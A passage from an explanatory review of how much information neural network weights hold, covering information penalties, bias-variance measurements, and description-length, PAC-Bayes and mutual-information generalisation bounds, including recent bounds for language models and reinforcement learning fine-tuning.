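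With true labels, the network can learn a rule instead of memorising each label. If the rule takes C nats, doing so adds βC to the objective and reduces the loss by up to 2.30n nats, so learning the rule can lower the objective as long as β is below 2.30n/C. With C = 20,000, this limit is 1.15 for 10,000 images and 5.75 for 50,000. Between β = 1 and this limit, the network can lower the objective by learning the rule, but not by memorising further labels one by one.

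Achille and Soatto tested these predictions on CIFAR-10. They trained the small AlexNet on random labels, with large batches and no weight decay. Near β = 1, the network switched from fitting the labels to learning nothing, whatever the size of the training set. With true labels, the network fitted the data without excessive overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. The information it needed levelled off at a value that depended little on the number of images.

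They then trained the AlexNet, a ResNet and a network made almost entirely of convolutional layers (All-CNN) on 10,000 random labels, with β between 0.01 and 100. All three switched sharply at a similar value of β, somewhat below 1, and the ResNet switched closest to 1. A switch below 1 makes sense because the penalty is only an upper bound on the information, so storing a label adds more than 2.30 nats to the penalty. If it added 3 nats, for example, the switch would come at β = 0.77.

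The failure to memorise above β = 1 is not strong evidence for the theory, because any training procedure that found the best solution would have to stop memorising there. For any proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is 1, the penalised loss with β ≥ 1 is at least 2.30n nats on average, and guessing achieves this with no information in the weights. At β = 1, for example, Blier and Ollivier's variational network learned nothing from random labels. It is more informative that networks did memorise at values of β not far below 1, because this means that noisy training can find weights whose penalty is not much larger than the information in the labels.

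Another experiment varied the share of random labels among 30,000 images, with β = 0.1, which is low enough for the network to fit all the labels. The bound on the information in the weights rose with the share of random labels, and was about 3 nats per image higher for fully random labels than for true ones. This is somewhat more than the 2.30 nats in a random label. Some of the excess probably comes from the bound, which treats the noise in each weight as independent.

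### Problems with the absolute number

The log-uniform prior leaves the constant in −½ Σ log αᵢ + constant arbitrary, as with the flatness bound. Achille and Soatto set it to zero, which does not affect training.

Cutting the prior off at a smallest and largest weight makes the constant finite, but its value then depends on the cut-offs. For weights of either sign with magnitudes between 10⁻⁸ and 1, the constant is 2.2 nats per weight. Lowering the smallest magnitude to 10⁻¹⁶ adds 0.69 nats for every weight whose noise is narrow compared with the range. For 1.39 million such weights, that adds 960,000 nats, eight times the information in 50,000 random labels. We can therefore use the formula to show that random labels take more information to fit than true ones, but not whether a network holds more or less information than its training labels.

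Mutual information fails as a measure for ordinary networks, which have no noise in their weights. If training always gives the same weights for the same data, I(w; D) equals the entropy of the weights, which is usually infinite for weights with unlimited precision, as the one-weight example shows when s goes to zero. I(w; D) is also a property of a whole training procedure over many possible training sets, while in practice there is one training set and one network. If that training set were the only possible one, I(w; D) would be zero.

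Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to estimate I(w; D) for ordinary training in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021). They assumed that the prior and the distribution of trained weights are both Gaussian, with covariances in proportion to each other. The information is then proportional to

n Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the change in the weights from a pre-trained starting point and F is the Fisher information matrix. This avoids storing F, because the sum needs only the product of Δ with the gradient of each batch. In small networks with four different activation functions, the estimate rose early in training and later fell.

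These assumptions are strong, and the formula gives only a relative number. The averaging step also looks wrong as printed. Wang and colleagues average each weight over recent training steps by taking the square root of the mean of its squares, which loses the weight's sign. A weight that stays at −0.5 would therefore have an average of 0.5 and count as having moved by 1.

### Information as a trade-off

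Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, dropped the requirement that the weights be random. Their definition applies to one trained network and one training set:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a distribution P over the weights, which fixes a code.
2. After training, choose a family of distributions Q, for example Gaussians centred on the trained weights.
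3. For a given β, find the Q that minimises the average training loss of weights drawn from Q, plus β KL(Q ‖ P).
4. The information in the weights at level β is KL(Q ‖ P) for that Q.

The noise in Q is added after training to measure the information in the weights, so the definition works for any training procedure. Raising β allows more noise and therefore a larger loss, so varying β gives a curve of information against accuracy.

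Take four weights near zero, a Gaussian P with standard deviation 1, and curvatures of the total loss of 1,000, 50, 1 and 0.01 in the four directions. For a direction with curvature h, the best noise variance is β/(h + β), and the information is

½ log(1 + h/β) − ½ h/(h + β)

(The paper drops the ½ from the curvature term of the loss, which changes some constants.)

| β | Information (nats) | Increase in loss (nats) |
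|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 62.6 |

The fraction h/(h + β) is the one in MacKay's effective number of parameters, with β as the threshold z. For a classifier that gets most training examples right, the Fisher information matrix can replace the Hessian. Achille and colleagues computed the trace of the Fisher matrix for ResNet-18s trained on subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes. The trace was lower for networks trained on fewer classes, as expected for a simpler task.

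When P is the average of Q over all possible training sets, the average of KL(Q ‖ P) is the mutual information I(w; D). No other P gives a lower average, so I(w; D) is the information under the best possible code. A Gaussian P with the same width for every weight is far easier to use but can give a much higher average.

Achille and colleagues could calculate both quantities for a model that estimated the mean of 100 random numbers and in which many weight settings gave the same prediction. I(w; D) was about 4 nats, while the measure using the best Gaussian P was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats. Changing the batch size moved the two measures in the same direction, so a loose measure can still rank training settings correctly.

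The definition also leaves P and Q open, so the absolute amount of information depends on how they are chosen. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that describing the weights of a typical network takes far more nats than describing the labels, so by this measure the network could simply have memorised its training set. They therefore look at how the information changes with β instead of its value at any one β.

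## Bias and variance when information is varied instead of size

Penalizing each nat of information in the weights by β makes it possible to vary how much information they hold without changing the number of weights. For a simple statistical model, exact formulas give the bias, variance and information at every β.

### An exactly solvable model

Suppose each of a model's d weights estimates a separate unknown number θ. There is one observation y of each θ, with Gaussian noise of variance s. The prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance t. As in Hinton and van Camp's method, training gives each weight its own Gaussian, with mean m and variance v, and minimises the average loss plus β times the KL divergence from the prior. For one weight, leaving out a constant, that is

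[(y − m)² + v]/(2s) + (β/2) [log(t/v) + (v + m²)/t − 1]

The derivative with respect to m is zero when (y − m)/s = βm/t. Solving for m gives the estimate

m = c y, where c = t/(t + βs)

and the same step for v gives v = cβs. At β = 0 the estimate is y itself, which is the least-squares answer. Raising β lowers c and pulls every estimate towards zero.

Averaged over many sets of observations, the estimate is cθ. The squared bias is therefore (1 − c)²θ², and the variance is c²s. Putting m and v into the KL divergence gives the information:

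½ [log(1 + t/(βs)) − c + c²y²/t]

A higher β raises the bias and lowers the variance and the information. Since c depends only on the product βs, a larger penalty on information changes the estimate in the same way as assuming noisier data.

Suppose there are 1,010 weights and the noise has variance 0.1. Ten useful weights have a true value of 1, and the other 1,000 are idle, with a true value of 0. Least squares has an expected squared error of 0.1 per weight, or 101 in total. With t = 1 for every weight and β = 1, c is 1/1.1 = 0.909. The ten useful weights have a total squared bias of 10 × 0.091² = 0.08, and all 1,010 weights have a total variance of 1,010 × 0.909² × 0.1 = 83.5. The information averages 1.2 nats for a useful weight and 0.79 for an idle one, so the idle weights account for 786 of the 798 nats. The table gives the expected results for other values of β, with squared errors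 summed over all the weights.

| β | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0 | 101 | 101 | unlimited |
| 1 | 0.08 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 798 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 111 |
| 101 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 0.03 |

The total error is U-shaped, with its minimum at β = 101. Even that minimum is a poor result, since predicting zero for everything gives an error of 10. The same c applies to every weight, so a penalty high enough to stop the idle weights from fitting noise also shrinks the useful ones to 9% of their observed values.

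### A prior that suits the problem

Now let t be 0.0001 for the 1,000 idle weights and 1 for the ten useful ones, with β still equal to 1. For an idle weight, c is 0.0001/0.1001, or about 0.001, so the idle weights together add only 0.0001 to the error. The useful weights add 0.08 of squared bias and 0.83 of variance. The total error is 0.91, slightly less than the 1.0 that least squares would give if it estimated only those ten. The information is 12.0 nats for the useful weights and 0.5 for all the idle ones, about 12.5 in total. MacKay's effective number of parameters, which here is the sum of the c values, falls from 918 to about 10.

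This gain comes from a prior that suits the problem, since lowering the information is not enough by itself. With t = 1 for every weight, a penalty coefficient of 42.5 on the information also reduces it to 12.5 nats, but the error is then 10.2, worse than predicting zero. A tight prior on the wrong weights is no better. If the ten useful weights have t = 0.0001 and ten of the idle ones have t = 1, the information is only 8.4 nats, but the error is 10.8.

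The 12.5 nats don't include the good prior's information about which weights matter. Identifying those ten among the 1,010 weights would take another 54 nats, but the total would still be far below 798. Finding them from the observations is harder. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so on average about one of the 1,000 idle observations would exceed 1 by chance, while half of the useful ones would fall below 1.

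The prior also determines how much extra weights lengthen the total message. At β = 1, each idle weight adds an average of 0.74 nats if t = 1, and less than a millionth of a nat if t = 0.0001. Minimising the message length therefore favours a small model under the first prior but gives almost no reason to prefer one size over another under the second. Wilson makes the same point about Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, in which the probability of the data is highest for a polynomial of intermediate order. According to Wilson, this happens only because Bishop gives every coefficient the same prior. With a prior that tightens for higher-order terms, the preferred order could be arbitrarily high.

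### Width and β in a convolutional network

Achille and Soatto compared the two ways of varying complexity in All-CNN, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. They first multiplied the number of filters in every layer by the same constant and trained with weight decay but no information penalty. As the number of weights grew, the test error levelled off instead of rising. They then kept the network at its standard size and trained it with the penalised loss at different values of β. The test error followed a U-shaped curve, because at high β the network contained too little information to fit the data well and at low β it overfitted.

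The theory predicts the U, but the evidence is limited to one network on one dataset. Achille and Soatto plotted β instead of the number of nats, and they did not measure bias and variance separately. Most penalties would give a similar curve, because a very strong one prevents learning and a very weak one allows overfitting. The width experiment used weight decay, which Hinton and van Camp showed to be a crude information penalty, so it does not show what happens to wide networks without any penalty. Measuring the information at each width would be a more direct test, since the theory implies that the information should level off along with the test error.

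### Direct measurements against width

Separating bias from variance requires training many networks on different training sets. Neal and colleagues drew 50 training sets for each width by sampling with replacement from one original set, and trained a network with one hidden layer on each. They used handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and noisy points from a sine wave. They applied no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, and generally kept training long after the networks fitted every example. Bias and variance both fell as width grew, even with only 100 digits to train on. In that experiment they had to tune the step size for each width, because bias did not fall steadily when every width used the same one. Since all 50 sets came from the same original, the measured variance leaves out differences between original sets.

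Neal and colleagues also split the variance by its source. Suppose two networks trained on one set predict 0.2 and 0.4, depending on their initial weights, and two trained on another set predict 0.6 and 0.8. The total variance is 0.05. The average variance within a set is 0.01, which comes from the randomness of training, and the variance between the two sets' averages, 0.3 and 0.7, is 0.04. They estimated the two parts from 100 networks per width, ten for each of ten training sets. The variance from training randomness fell with width once the networks were overparameterised. The variance from the training set rose slowly and then levelled off.

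The information in the weights measures only what they hold about the training set, so it can explain only the variance that comes from the training set. That variance levels off, as the theory suggests, but the total variance fell because the variance from other sources fell.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a different pattern in networks closer to those used in practice. They trained a ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, with 2 to 64 filters in its narrowest layers, where the standard number is 16. To get independent training sets, they split the CIFAR-10 images into two halves of 25,000 and trained a network on each, and they did this for three random splits. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. Test error fell throughout because the variance was small compared with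 the bias. The same pattern appeared with other architectures and datasets.

If bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls, the shape of the error curve depends on their relative sizes. Error falls steadily if bias dominates, rises and then falls if variance dominates, and shows double descent if each dominates over part of the range. Yang and colleagues produced double descent by replacing some training labels with random ones, which raised the variance.

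They also solved a simplified case, a two-layer linear network whose first layer is random and fixed. Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of inputs, with γ below 1. The network can represent only the part of the true function that lies in the directions its first layer picks out, which on average is a fraction γ. With unlimited data, no noise in the labels and almost no penalty on the weights, the error is the remaining fraction, 1 − γ. The prediction averaged over random first layers is γ times the truth, so the squared bias is (1 − γ)² and the variance is γ(1 − γ). The variance peaks at 0.25 when γ = 1/2 and is 0.19 at both γ = 1/4 and γ = 3/4, while the bias falls steadily as γ increases. All of this variance comes from the random first layer, because the data are unlimited.

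Yang and colleagues repeated the ResNet34 experiment with the cross-entropy loss, whose bias-variance decomposition averages predictions with a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average prediction is 0.75. The bias is −log 0.75 = 0.29 nats. The variance is the average KL divergence from this prediction to the two networks' predictions, 0.11 nats. Bias and variance add up to the average loss of 0.40 nats. With 10,000 training images, bias again fell steadily and variance rose and then fell, but this time the variance was large enough to make the test loss rise before it fell.

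Increasing depth produces something closer to the classical trade-off. Yang and colleagues found that deeper networks usually had lower bias and higher variance, though the variance changed by only about 0.01, much less than the bias did. Neal and colleagues also found that variance rose with depth. In their best-controlled experiment, going from 25 to 200 layers raised the test error by only about 0.1 percentage points.

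### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, gives bias and variance profiles for two other kinds of convolutional network, Wide-ResNets and DenseNets. With the cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, bias fell as the number of weights grew, and variance eventually fell too.

*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) reports measurements on an image transformer that combines what separate training runs learned about satellite photographs and traffic signs. The measurements used 20 training sets for each amount of data. The number of trainable weights that gave the lowest expected test error differed between settings, even though the architecture and pair of tasks stayed the same.

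Diffusion models are an exception to the pattern that bias falls as networks grow. These models learn to generate images by predicting the noise added to training images, with squared error as the loss. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks of many sizes, from about 29,000 to 240 million weights, on small grey photographs of faces. To measure bias and variance, they trained ten networks at each size on separate sets of 2,048 images, with four fixed noise patterns per image. As the networks grew, the variance peaked and then fell, as in classification. But the bias started to rise before the variance peaked, and it stayed high in the largest networks.

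The bias rises because the function that minimises the training loss differs from the one that would work for new faces. The minimising function moves every noisy picture towards one of the training images, and larger networks get closer to this function. Memorising the training set therefore raises the bias as well as the variance, so a low variance doesn't show that a network has stored little about its training images.

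Large diffusion models can still do well. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training at the point of lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and the loss fell steadily as the number of weights grew. Stopping early had the same effect on these networks as a well-chosen penalty had in their theoretical model. They used only one dataset, and their networks were much smaller than the leading image generators.

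*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the words bias and variance in a different sense. Its variance comes from asking one trained model the same question at least 30 times, with different random choices and sometimes different examples in the prompt. In language models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up more of the error when the models reasoned for longer. This variance doesn't measure how much a model would change with another training set, so the result is not evidence about overfitting.

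The choice of what to redraw matters in theoretical work too. Yang and colleagues point out that some earlier analyses kept the training inputs fixed and redrew only the noise in the outputs. Any error that depends on the choice of training inputs then counts as bias, which is why the bias also peaks in those analyses.

### Which version of the trade-off survives

The bias-variance decomposition is an algebraic identity, so it holds for networks of any size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that double descent does not contradict the decomposition and only shows that variance can fall again after rising. The measurements contradict only the separate assumption that variance keeps rising as a network gets wider.

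Whether test error follows a U-shaped curve depends on what the horizontal axis measures. When the axis measures the number of weights, test error can fall steadily, level off, or fall a second time after rising (double descent). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, and suggests that early stopping and the training algorithm may be the reason.

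Measuring complexity by the size of the weights instead of their number removes double descent in some models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, derived how test error relates to the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) in linear regression and in models with random features. When a model has too few weights to fit the training data exactly, test error falls and then rises as the norm grows. Above that threshold, adding weights shrinks the norm, and test error rises with the norm. Two models on opposite sides of the threshold can have the same norm, in which case the overparameterised one has the lower test error. Wang, Chen and colleagues do not claim that the norm is the best measure of complexity.

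Information has the same limitation, since 12.5 nats corresponded to an error of 0.91 under one prior and 10.2 under another. The classical trade-off therefore holds in a narrower form, in which lowering the penalty on information reduces bias and increases variance for a fixed model and a fixed prior. This is exact in the Gaussian example and plausible for All-CNN, where test error follows the expected U-shaped curve. The experiments that measured bias and variance in networks varied width, depth or the number of weights, so they don't establish whether the variance due to the training set levels off because the information in the weights levels off.

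## What a short description guarantees about test error, and when it fails

There are few short messages, so few networks can have short descriptions. A training algorithm that produces one of these networks is therefore unlikely to have fit the training set by luck. A theorem based on this idea bounds test error using the number of bits in the description and the number of training examples, regardless of the number of weights.

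### A guarantee from counting messages

If someone chooses a network before seeing the data, and the n training examples are independent, the training error is an average of n independent losses whose expected value is the test error. If each loss also lies between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, shows that the test error exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For 50,000 examples and t = 0.01, this bound is about 0.00005.

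A trained network is different. Training searches a huge number of networks for one with a low training error, and the winner's error may be low partly by luck. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every network at once:

1. Fix a code before seeing the data, and let L be the length in bits of a network's description.
2. Choose a total risk of failure δ, such as 0.05, and allow each network a share of it equal to δ × 2^(−L).
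3. By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most δ. The probability that the guarantee fails for at least one network is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most δ too.
4. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The guarantee holds for any training algorithm, because its derivation doesn't depend on the algorithm. Wilson adds that the prior behind the code doesn't have to be one used in training or one that contains the true function.

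The limit on test error is tighter for a network with no training errors. A network with test error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, and setting this equal to δ × 2^(−L) gives the largest ε that the guarantee allows. The table applies both formulas to 50,000 examples with δ = 0.05.

| What the description holds | Bits | Limit on the gap | Limit on test error if training error is zero |
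|---|---|---|---|
| A million 32-bit weights | 32,000,000 | 14.9 | 1.00 |
| Every training label, ten classes | 166,000 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| A network compressed to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| A network compressed to 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first row is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The second row has to be vacuous because a network that stores every label could equally well have stored random ones, and its test error would then be 90%. The tighter formula gives exactly that figure. The general formula gives a gap below 1 only if the description takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example, however many weights the network has.

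Havasi and colleagues' compressed LeNet-5 takes about 24,000 bits and was trained on 60,000 images. If nothing in the code depended on those images, the gap between its training and test error is at most 37 percentage points. This guarantee is very loose, since the true test error is 0.7%, but it is far better than the 90% error of guessing. Their compressed VGG-16 takes about 3 million bits, and its limit on the gap is 460 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 100.

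The bound also creates a trade-off much like the one between bias and variance. Suppose one network takes 1,000 bits and has a training error of 20%, and another takes 10,000 bits and has a training error of 5%. With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees test errors of at most 28% and 31%, so the simpler network has the better guarantee. With 500,000 examples, the limits fall to 23% and 13%, and the more complex network has the better guarantee.

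A test set is a better way to estimate a network's test error than the description-length bound. The network did not depend on the test examples, so the term with L disappears, and 10,000 test images give a margin of 0.012. The bound is still interesting because it derives a small gap between training and test error from a property of the trained network, and so might explain the gap.

### The PAC-Bayes and mutual-information versions

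PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single network with a distribution Q over weights, like the one that Hinton and van Camp trained. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q, and P is a prior fixed before anyone sees the data. The KL term is the net length of the bits-back message. If Q puts all its probability on one network, the KL divergence is L ln 2, and the formula matches the previous one except for a slightly larger last term (9.1 nats instead of 3.0 for 50,000 examples).

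Using a distribution Q over weights instead of precise values can greatly lower the limit on the gap. In the earlier bits-back example, the data determined a thousand weights and left a million at their prior. Sending precise values for all of them takes about 10.6 million nats, which gives a limit of 10.3. The KL divergence is only 5,230 nats, which gives a limit of 0.23. However, this guarantee applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q, not to one particular set of weights.

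Xu and Raginsky proved the mutual-information version in 2017. It averages over training sets as well as over weights:

average gap ≤ √(I(w; D) / (2n))

I(w; D) is the average KL term under the best possible prior, so it is never larger than the average KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound. But a bound based on I(w; D) applies to the training procedure on average, while a PAC-Bayes bound holds for the training set at hand.

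Both versions compare weights paired with the training set that produced them to the same weights paired with an unrelated set from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the unrelated pairs, so large gaps between training and test error are extremely rare among them. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives both kinds of bound from one inequality that limits how much more likely an event can be for real pairs than for unrelated ones. In a simple case, an event with probability q for unrelated pairs has probability at most (I(w; D) + ln 2)/ln(1/q) for real pairs, where I(w; D) is the information the weights hold about the data. With 50,000 examples, q is at most 2e^(−1000) for a gap of 0.1 or more. If the weights hold 100 nats about the data, such a gap occurs with probability at most about 10%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that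 the practical implications of their tighter bounds are not yet clear.

### From small networks to language models

For many years these formulas gave only vacuous results for real networks. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples, by optimising the distribution Q. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, describe this and related work from that time as mostly limited to small networks or networks with random weights. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues related the prior term to the compressed size of the trained network, and in 2024 extended the approach to language models.

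The theorem needs independent examples, but neighbouring words in a language model's training text are not independent. If each document counts as one example, a modern model has hundreds of times more weights than examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a non-vacuous bound then requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades its performance. Later work therefore bounds a quantity that compares, at each position in the training text, the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text.

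Finzi and colleagues used this idea for models trained with data in proportion to their size. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how loss depends on model size and data, a fixed computing budget is best spent on about 20 training tokens per weight. A model rounded to b bits per weight then has b/20 bits of description per token. In nats, this is C = 0.69b/20, plus a negligible amount for the risk of failure. Their bound is

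test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + loss added by rounding

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the next token a probability close to zero. Finzi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, about 10% in their example, which adds the term √(2C) to the bound.

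For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight, C is about 1/9 and ln V is about 11. The four added terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats per token. Training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a test loss below about 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform guessing. An earlier bound by Lotfi and colleagues used the square root of C in its leading term, which would make that term 2.6 here instead of 1.2.

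Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They used checkpoints from when each model had read about 20 tokens per weight, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. The largest model no longer worked after rounding, so they left it out. For the others, the guaranteed test loss fell as the models grew, as did the training loss, the loss variation and the loss from rounding, though the last two contributed only a fraction of a nat. The terms C ln V and √(2C) make up most of the bound, and they stayed the same because every model had the same number of bits per token.

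This result is close to counting parameters, because C is the number of weights per token times a fixed number of bits. C is small because the models have far fewer weights than training tokens, so the bound doesn't test whether a network with more weights than examples holds little information. C would fall with scale only if larger models held fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues found signs of this with a prequential code, although that code gave looser bounds at the sizes they tested. The guarantee also applies only to new tokens after contexts from the training text, so it doesn't directly cover new documents.

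### Guarantees for reinforcement learning

The guarantee can be much tighter when the description only has to cover a change to an existing model. For Lamb and colleagues' 91-bit change to a safety classifier, the simple formula would limit the gap between training and test error to 0.08 with 5,000 examples.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the idea to a common way of training language models after pretraining, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The theorem is harder to apply here because the model's answers are random and the randomness depends on the weights. Zhu and colleagues generate the random numbers separately, from a distribution that does not depend on the model, so each answer is a fixed function of the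 question, the random numbers and the change to the weights. The limit on the gap is the earlier square-root term multiplied by 1 + 1/√k, where k is the number of answers sampled per question. They used k = 64, so the extra randomness raised the limit by only an eighth.

The difficult part was finding a change with a short description that also performs well. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The change took the form of an ordinary adapter.
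2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student's adapter had very few adjustable numbers, which fixed random matrices expanded into changes to the full weights.
3. They rounded those numbers to five levels, or 2.3 bits each.

The teacher can be any size because the theorem counts only the bits in the final description. On average, the student's change was 14,796 times as compressible as the teacher's, and the student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the teacher and trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

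The experiments covered four kinds of task: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. Each had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the base model's and 6 to 11% below the student model's. In every domain except database queries, the limit on the gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones was 7 to 8%. With 456,000 mathematics questions, a limit of that size corresponds to a description of a few thousand bits. An ordinary adapter for the same model gave vacuous bounds even at its smallest size.

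The guarantee covers the student, not the stronger teacher, and only for questions from the same source as the training questions. It also requires that the base model, which serves as the prior, did not depend on the training questions. Some of these come from older public collections, such as the MMLU exam questions, that may have been in the pretraining text. If they were, the prior was not fixed before the data, and the guarantee for that domain is weaker than it looks.

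### Guarantees for a modified network

Than and Phan object, fairly, that compression bounds are about the wrong network. A bound applies to the rounded, pruned or randomised network, and nothing in the theorem limits how far that network's test error is from the original's. People can measure the difference, and it was small for the compressed LeNet-5 and VGG-16, but measuring it uses test data.

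One bound applies to unmodified networks. To compute it, one divides the input space into regions, counts the training examples in each, and adds a term based on those counts to the training error. The reported values are non-vacuous for all 30 ImageNet networks tested, which had up to 600 million weights. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound was 0.3.

The bound cannot be correct as stated, because the added term does not depend on the network or on how it was trained. For the vision transformer, this term is at most 0.3. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on randomly labelled ImageNet had a training error of about 5%, so with the same regions the formula would limit its test error to about 35%. Its actual test error was 99.9%. The proof sketch keeps the network fixed while the training set varies, but a trained network depends on its training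 set. The formula could still hold for examples left out of training, but a test set already provides that kind of guarantee.

### Information the network never uses

Weights can contain information that has no effect on predictions. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier with a single weight w that outputs "yes" if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than w. The first few digits of w determine nearly all the outputs, so a contrived training algorithm could store the whole training set in the later digits.

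With 50,000 examples, a 16-bit threshold has a gap of at most 0.012 between training and test error. If each input takes 16 bits, storing all the inputs in the threshold's later digits adds 800,000 bits and raises the limit to 2.4, though the test error hardly changes. Here, cutting off the extra digits easily gives a shorter description, but in a large network nobody knows which information has little effect on test error.

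Mutual information has the same problem, and it is usually infinite for training without randomness. Steinke and Zakynthinou avoided infinite values by using conditional mutual information instead. They group 2n examples into n pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which example goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information measures how much the weights reveal about the coin tosses to someone who knows all 2n examples. It cannot exceed one bit per pair, or 0.69n nats in total. But it reaches this maximum if every choice of training set gives different weights, and the limit on the gap is then 1.18.

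Harutyunyan and colleagues replaced the weights with the network's predictions. For each pair, they measure how much the predictions on its two examples reveal about the coin toss. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that

average gap ≤ average over pairs of √(2 × information about the coin toss)

Computing predictions from the weights cannot add information, so this bound is never worse than the same bound for weights. Digits of the weights that do not affect predictions do not add to the bound.

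Suppose a network gets every training example right and 5% of new ones wrong, so the gap between training and test error is 0.05. If each new example has a 5% chance of an error, each pair reveals 0.035 nats about its coin toss on average, and the bound on the gap is 0.26. If instead the network always gets a particular 5% of examples wrong unless it trained on them, about 10% of pairs reveal their coin toss completely and the others reveal nothing, so the bound is 0.12.

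In experiments, the bound based on predictions was usually within a small factor of the gap between training and test error. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. Widening a small network that tells the digits 4 and 9 apart, from 200,000 weights to 3 million, hardly changed the results. Adding noise to the gradient steps keeps an earlier bound, based on the information in the weights, finite. After the ResNet-50 trained this way for one pass through the data, the gap was about 2%, the bound based on predictions was 10%, and the one based on weights was 45%.

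This is evidence that the information in a network's predictions matters more than the information in its weights, which weakens the case for measuring complexity by the weights alone. However, the bound isn't a practical way to certify test error, because calculating it requires n examples outside the training set, and anyone who has them can measure the test error directly.

### Problems that cannot be learned with few bits

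The unused digits in the threshold example are avoidable, but in stochastic convex optimisation even the best algorithms sometimes have to put a great deal of information into the weights. Here the loss on each example is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, and the weights stay within a ball of fixed radius. Some algorithms, including a form of gradient descent, come within ε of the best possible test loss using about 1/ε² examples, however many weights there are.

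Suppose each example z is a list of d random signs, each divided by √d, and the loss is the squared distance between z and the weights w. The signs are fair coin tosses, and training sets w to the average of 100 examples. The training loss is 0.99 and the test loss is 1.01, so the gap is 0.02 for any d. But w records how many of the 100 signs were positive in each coordinate, which takes 3.03 nats per coordinate, or about 3 million nats when d is a million. Since the loss can range from 0 to 4, the mutual-information bound then guarantees only that the gap is at most about 490.

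For fair signs, an algorithm could avoid this by always answering w = 0, which needs no information, but it would fail if some coordinates had unknown biases. Livni (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* that for any algorithm that learns from a number of examples that does not grow with d, some source of data forces I(w; D) to grow in proportion to d. Adding noise to the weights does not help, because noise strong enough to remove the information also ruins the accuracy. These problems are not hard to learn, since Livni uses the same squared-distance loss, for which a classical argument shows that the gap shrinks as 1/√n for any d.

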